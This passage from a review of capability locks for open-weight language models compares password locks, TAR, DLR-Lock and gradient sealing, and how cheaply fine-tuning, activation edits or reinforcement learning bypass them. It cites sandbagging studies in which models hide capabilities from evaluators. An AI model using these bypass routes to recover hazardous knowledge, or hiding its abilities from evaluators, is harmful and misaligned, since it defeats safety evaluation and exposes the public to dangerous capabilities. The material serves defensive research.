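*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaylorMLP, which makes the released model slower to run than the original. The developer converts some of the model's layers into Taylor series, which approximate a function near a chosen point by adding up terms, and publishes the numbers needed to compute those terms instead of the original weights. More terms usually give a closer approximation. The converted models produced the same tokens as the originals but took more than four times as long.

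Everyone therefore gets the model's full ability, but the developer can reserve the fast version for customers. This could deter a company that wants to serve millions of requests without paying. It would do little to restrict a dangerous capability, because someone who needs only one answer can wait for it.

Cheng and colleagues' OML proposal describes a developer's ideal model, which is open (users can run it themselves), monetisable (the owner gets paid) and loyal (it works only for purposes the owner has approved). The designs above sacrifice different parts of this ideal.

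| Design | What runs on the user's machine | Contact with the developer | Can the developer cut off a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locket | Nothing | For every request | Yes |
| SLIP | Most of the model | Throughout every reply | Yes |
| ProDiF | The whole model, partly in trusted hardware | To deliver the protected weights | Only if the hardware enforces it |
| CryptoTensors | The whole model | To obtain the key | Not after the user has copied the decrypted weights |
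| TaylorMLP | The whole model, slowly | None after the download | No |

The first version of OML can detect unauthorised use but doesn't prevent it. The developer trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, which are called fingerprints. If an unlicensed service gives those answers, the developer has evidence that the service is running the model and can demand payment. An unlicensed user still gets the model's full accuracy with no added delay, so fingerprints can support a commercial licence but can't keep a dangerous capability from anyone.

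## Whether fine-tuning restores the hidden capability, and what raises its price

A server can refuse a request, but a lock on a published model has to withstand any change an attacker makes to the file. The main test of such a lock is how much data and computation someone needs to recover the hidden ability without the key.

### Finding the key, bypassing the lock or teaching the skill again

An attacker who finds the key gets the same access as authorised users. The difficulty of finding it depends on the lock. A near-synonym can open a wake-word lock, but the published attacks on token bijections recovered only a small part of the mapping. An attacker can also bypass the lock without learning the key, by changing the model until it shows an ability it already has. A third option is to teach the skill from scratch, which works on any suitable model, locked or not.

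A lock is only as strong as the cheapest of these routes:

cost of breaking the lock = min(cost of finding the key, cost of bypassing the lock, cost of teaching the skill)

A lock therefore can't raise the price of obtaining a skill above what it costs to learn the skill elsewhere. If training on public data can instill the skill for $200, an attacker needs to spend at most $200 to get it despite the lock.

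Fine-tuning can either bypass the lock or reteach the ability, so a high score after an attack doesn't show which one happened. To find out, an evaluator can fine-tune a similar model that never had the ability on the same examples. If the locked model reaches a target score after 10 examples and the comparison model needs 10,000, the lock only hid the ability. If both need 10,000, the attacker gained no advantage by starting with the locked model. The evaluator can also test the attacked model on material that the attacker's examples leave out, as El Feghali and colleagues did with their fictitious biographies.

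### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) report the best-known measurements in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They wanted to know whether safety evaluators could uncover an ability that a model hides, so their encouraging results for evaluators are evidence against relying on such a lock as a defence.

They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to give strong answers when the prompt began and ended with a password. Without the password, the models learned to imitate a much weaker model, usually with 1 billion parameters. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" A wrong password appeared in 80% of the training prompts with weak answers, a precaution that Identity Lock does not take.

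The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering MMLU questions. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. A worked solution gives the model far more to learn from than a letter does, and is harder to memorise.

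Using a different password for each domain did little to stop fine-tuning from restoring hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some models this way, then trained them on 512 demonstrations from one domain. Performance usually recovered in the other domains too, though less consistently on MMLU. If a company sold access to mathematics and programming under different passwords, an attack on one lock would therefore probably weaken the other.

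Larger models have been no harder to unlock. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fully restored the hidden capability in password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B by training on one correct demonstration of the locked task. Training on tasks that the models had never hidden did not work, so an attacker needs an example of the locked task.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the timing of the lock matters, using small models on a toy task. Models that learned the password rule from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it in later fine-tuning, but the total was still small.

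### When good demonstrations are scarce

The quality of the demonstrations matters more than the quantity. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from Llama 7B, many of them wrong, the models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password. Adding more of these answers didn't close the gap. On the code-explanation task, even good reference answers left a large gap, but training on answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate closed it.

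This limits attackers who want a dangerous ability because they lack the expertise themselves, since they may be unable to write a correct demonstration or recognise one. But one capable person can unlock the model for everyone.

Some attackers can't write good answers but can check them, for instance by running a program against tests. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated such attackers with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a reward. This restored most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solved a problem, because there were hardly any correct answers to reward. Training the model on a few mediocre demonstrations first often helped.

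A lock that makes the model refuse, as Identity Lock does, should give such an attacker even fewer good answers to reward than one that makes it answer badly. But it probably won't stop someone with good demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models to produce random tokens without the password, and these took only slightly more demonstrations to unlock.

Training on the weak model's own answers slightly improved the locked models on two of the four tasks. A customer who fine-tunes a locked model might therefore unintentionally weaken the lock.

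### Changing a model's internal values

An attacker may not have to retrain the model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, altered a few of a model's internal values while it ran. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the denial gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. On programming tasks, the edits worked on three models specialised in code but were unreliable on a general one.

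These figures overstate the danger from someone who has never had the password. Le and colleagues found the edit by comparing the model's internal values when it was locked and unlocked, and in the main experiments they unlocked it with the password. Someone who already has the password doesn't need to bypass it. The result matters more for revoking access, because a customer could use temporary access to make a permanent edit and share it. An edit that Le and colleagues derived from school science questions also released hidden answers about hazardous subjects.

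One lock resisted the edits that Le and colleagues tried. It was their reproduction of the hardened lock from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), which adds circuit-breaking to a password lock. Circuit-breaking trains the model to divert its internal values from their normal course when it would otherwise use the forbidden ability. The model diverted them again after every fixed edit and never returned to coherent writing. This shows resistance to only one kind of attack, and circuit-breaking has done badly against fine-tuning elsewhere, as the tests of TAR below show.

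### What this implies for secret input encodings

Unlike a password lock, AlienLM doesn't train the model to do badly without the key, so an attacker may have less to undo.

The attacker can train the adapted model on ordinary English, which it could process fluently before the customer adapted it. Kim and Kang's experiment with an aligned embedding table suggests that this could work quickly, because most of the model can apparently work the same way whichever code the text is in. Training on ordinary text might then need to repair only the first and last steps.

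Greenblatt and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a language and a notation as the key. They trained one model to solve mathematics problems well in Spanish with plain-character formulas and badly in English with the usual notation, and they trained another to do the reverse. In both cases, training on a few good examples in the weak format restored the ability there, even though the model had seen no correct answers in that format while learning the lock. Reinforcement learning also worked about as well as it did against ordinary passwords.

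Locking a model to Spanish is much easier than locking it to a secret token bijection, because the model was already trained on a lot of Spanish. This difference mainly affects how hard the lock is to install, since an attacker who retrains the model on plain English is returning it to the kind of text it was originally trained on in either case.

Kim and Kang didn't attack AlienLM this way, so they report no recovery rate. A suitable test would start with a model that has learned a customer's private facts only in encoded form. The evaluator would fine-tune both this adapted model and the public original on half of those facts in plain English, then ask both about the other half. If the adapted model answered more questions correctly, the encoding would have failed to contain what the customer taught it. Until a model passes such a test, a developer shouldn't rely on an input encoding to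 keep an ability from someone who has the adapted weights.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

If a few examples can undo a lock, a developer might try to make the model harder to retrain. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential early attempt, TAR (tampering attack resistance). TAR removes knowledge of a hazardous subject for every user, with no key to unlock it, and tries to stop anyone from restoring it.

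The developer first suppresses the knowledge with an existing method, then repeatedly simulates an attack. For the hazardous subjects, each simulated attack fine-tuned a copy of the model for 64 steps. The developer then adjusted the original weights so that the attacked copy would do worse, using the objective

λ₁ × average of L_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, L_resist is high when the attack succeeds, and L_retain is high when the model loses its ordinary abilities. The two λ values set the balance between these two losses.

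When Tamirisa and colleagues chose an L_resist that maximised the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error jump in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. An L_resist that rewarded the model for being uncertain about the next token worked throughout the simulated attack.

Llama 3 8B was tested on WMDP, a set of four-option questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and on the MMLU subjects unrelated to each hazard. Scores are percentages, and random guessing gives 25.

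| Hazardous subject | Unrelated MMLU subjects, undefended → TAR | WMDP, undefended → TAR | WMDP with TAR, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 → 54.7 | 70.5 → 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 → 56.5 | 47.8 → 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 → 60.7 | 46.4 → 23.6 | 28.6 |

Scores on the unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 points. After correcting for guessing, the biosecurity model kept 70% of its knowledge of those subjects. RMU, an unlearning method that lowered those scores by only 1.5 points, gave little protection. The attacks raised the RMU model's WMDP biosecurity score from 31.2 to 64.9.

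TAR protected refusals less well. After fine-tuning, attacks on the TAR model still drew harmful answers 64% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. With representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking technique that resisted Le and colleagues' edits, the model kept a conversation score of 8.0 but gave harmful answers 85% of the time.

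Averages over attacks also overstate a defence's strength, because a real attacker can try several and keep the best result. Tamirisa and colleagues tested with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, and they acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style methods and some learning rates not used in its training. According to Sakamoto and colleagues, tests by Qi and colleagues (2025) then showed that simple changes to an attacker's training settings break existing defences of this general type.

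### DLR-Lock: making training expensive

DLR-Lock, the Apple method introduced by Sakamoto and colleagues, changes the model's structure. They first explain why disguising the weights alone isn't enough.

Besides rescaling two matrices, a developer could insert an invertible matrix A and its inverse between two consecutive linear layers:

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁

The output doesn't change, but a badly chosen A makes the separate matrices difficult to train. The attacker can multiply them together, which removes A, and then factor the product in a standard way. Some attackers could skip this step. In a small experiment with the rescaling trick, basic gradient descent diverged or stalled, but Adam, a widely used training method, converged at every learning rate tested.

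Sakamoto and colleagues also tried to find weights for a small image classifier that were naturally hard to train with gradient descent. They used gradient descent for the search too, and none of the runs found suitable weights without changing what the network did.

#### How the replacement layers work

DLR-Lock relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A model that is only producing answers can discard its intermediate results as it goes. Training uses these results to calculate how each weight should change, so it must store them or compute them again.

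Each block of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a wide but shallow network. DLR-Lock replaces it with a long chain of thin layers:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(Vᵢ norm(hᵢ))

The matrix Vᵢ reduces a list of d values to r values, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and Uᵢ expands the result back to d values. The norm function rescales the input, and αᵢ is a learned number that controls how much the layer adds.

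A thin layer has about 2dr weights, and the original MLP has 3dm, where m is its internal width. With d = 1,024, m = 3,072 and r = 32, about 144 thin layers fit into the same number of weights, or 141 after allowing for the norm function. Training must store about 3d values per token for each thin layer, or roughly 430,000 per token in one block, compared with perhaps 10,000 for the original MLP.

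The developer installs the lock by training each chain to copy the MLP it replaces. The developer then trains all the chains together so that the whole model's predictions match the original's.

#### The locking factor

Sakamoto and colleagues define security as a ratio of costs. A lock has a locking factor κ if, for any task and any target score p,

GPU-hours to bring the locked model to p ≥ κ × GPU-hours to bring the original model to p

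They prove that κ grows at least in proportion to d/r, which is 32 in the example above, but the proof assumes that the attacker stores every intermediate result. An attacker can instead use gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that recomputes those results, with about a third more computation and far less memory. The proof doesn't cover this case, so useful values of κ have to come from experiments.

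Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the original and locked versions of Qwen3 0.6B on Wikipedia articles. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens and 109 times as much running time to reach its best result as the original needed to reach that same result. It never reached the original's best result. For Qwen3 1.7B, the locked model needed 10 times as many tokens and 189 times as much running time.

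The barrier is lower than the running times suggest because the locked model's training code was poorly optimised. Standard compilation reduced its time per training step from 24 times the original's to 5.3 times. With compilation, an attacker's total running time would be about 25 times the original's (4.8 × 5.3), rather than 109 times. A fine-tuning job that normally costs $100 would then cost about $2,500, which could deter a hobbyist but not a company or a state.

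How much more fine-tuning a locked model needs also depends on the task. On models that Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained themselves, learning to classify the sentiment of a sentence took almost as few steps with the lock as without it, though each step was slower. On source code, the locked models needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as the originals and ended up about as good.

#### What users lose

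These are the accuracies, in percent, of three Qwen3 models before and after locking. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.3 → 36.8 | 55.4 → 48.5 | 73.0 → 58.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 55.9 → 50.7 | 70.2 → 68.1 | 80.9 → 76.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.7 → 29.0 | 43.0 → 38.9 | 56.7 → 49.7 |
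| HellaSwag | 47.3 → 43.5 | 60.4 → 56.2 | 74.9 → 70.1 |
| WinoGrande | 56.4 → 55.2 | 61.5 → 60.0 | 68.1 → 68.2 |
| BoolQ | 63.8 → 63.8 | 77.6 → 78.1 | 86.6 → 83.5 |
| PIQA | 67.3 → 65.3 | 72.3 → 70.9 | 77.8 → 75.7 |
| Average | 52.1 → 49.2 | 62.9 → 60.1 | 74.0 → 68.9 |

The average losses were 3 to 5 points, but knowledge fell much more. The 8B model lost 15 points on MMLU and kept 69% of its score after correction for guessing, about the same as the TAR biosecurity model. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that DLR-Lock preserves the original capabilities.

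Sakamoto and colleagues blame their lack of Qwen's original training data and their decision to give the 8B model no more training text than the smaller ones. A developer locking its own model could fix both problems. When Sakamoto and colleagues locked models they had pretrained themselves, no benchmark score fell by more than 2.9 points. But those models scored at chance on MMLU even before locking, so locking could not meaningfully lower their MMLU scores. They also solved under 3% of GSM8K problems, and the Qwen3 tests include no generated answers, so the effect of locking on mathematical reasoning and long replies is unknown.

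The locked model is also slower to run, even with custom software. With the deepest chains, Qwen3 8B took 3.5 times as long as the original to process a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, and 1.2 times as long for 32,768 tokens. These figures don't include generating the reply. The slowdown is worst when few tokens are processed together, and a model usually generates its reply one token at a time, so a chatbot user would probably notice the delay.

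Shorter chains reduce the delay. With 17 thin layers per block, reading 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens each took 1.09 times as long as in the original model, compared with 2.35 times with 143 layers. But shorter chains didn't make the model learn any better in fine-tuning. Even a single replacement layer left the locked model with about the same shortfall as 142 did. Depth therefore increases the memory and time an attacker needs but doesn't explain the shortfall, which Sakamoto and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the old and new structures. The replacement layers also saw far less text than the original MLPs did in pretraining, which might explain some of the shortfall.

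#### Attacks by people who know the method

Sakamoto and colleagues, who developed DLR-Lock, also ran all the attacks on it described here. Training only LoRA adapters on the attention layers, which DLR-Lock doesn't modify, was faster than retraining the whole model but gave a worse result. The frozen chains still required storing about 70 gigabytes of values for a batch of 8,192 tokens, so training without checkpointing ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't help the attacker either.

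The most serious attack reverses the lock by training ordinary MLPs to copy the thin chains. For Qwen3 0.6B, this took about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, slightly more than installing the lock and about 50 times as many as one ordinary fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving at that point. Attackers who lacked the text used for locking could use other web text, but they made slower progress.

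Because the model is small, fifty fine-tuning runs would take about five hours on a processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100. The real time would be longer, since this estimate leaves out running the locked model as a teacher. A larger model would take more compute to unlock, but once someone has published the unlocked copy, anyone can fine-tune it with little compute.

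#### Who pays, and what the lock leaves open

On Sakamoto and colleagues' own 8B model, DLR-Lock made training take 16.5 times as long on ordinary instructions and 16.9 times as long on harmful answers. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would therefore be slowed about as much as an attacker.

Because anyone can still run the locked model, a developer could combine DLR-Lock with a secret phrase, but that might add little. If one demonstration and a few minutes of training can bypass the phrase, an attacker could still finish in an afternoon even if training took 25 times as long. DLR-Lock is more useful when the model lacks the dangerous skill and the attacker would need a long training run to teach it.

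### Gradient sealing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to make only a forbidden subject hard to learn. Their method relies on many neurons giving almost the same output for all strongly negative inputs. Training adjusts a neuron's incoming weights according to how much its output changes with its input, so these weights barely change when the input is strongly negative.

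The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on examples from the forbidden subject and notes which neurons become more active. The developer then returns to the original model and trains it to push those neurons into the flat region for text on that subject while keeping its other abilities.

Unlike DLR-Lock, this method leaves harmless fine-tuning nearly unaffected. After training on economics text, three sealed models predicted that text about as well as unsealed ones. Li and colleagues also adjusted every defended model to keep at least 95% of its original usefulness before comparing the models' resistance. That limits the loss for ordinary users, although the main results don't show how much of it occurs on each benchmark.

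In tests by Li and colleagues, sealing protected Qwen3.5 9B only when the attacker and defender used the same facts. The tests measured whether models could learn facts about invented authors, scored by how much of each answer an attacker could extract. Sealing lowered the score to 45.1% when both used the same facts. When they used different facts about the same authors, the model scored 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without any defence. A real attacker will normally have different examples from the defender's.

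Sealing looked better on hazardous knowledge, but much of its apparent strength on this test may come from a weak attack. After Li and colleagues attacked Zephyr 7B for 125 steps at a low learning rate, the biosecurity score was 34.1% with sealing and 65.4% without a defence. RMU scored 34.8% in the same test, yet it failed almost completely when Tamirisa and colleagues attacked a different model, mostly for 500 steps.
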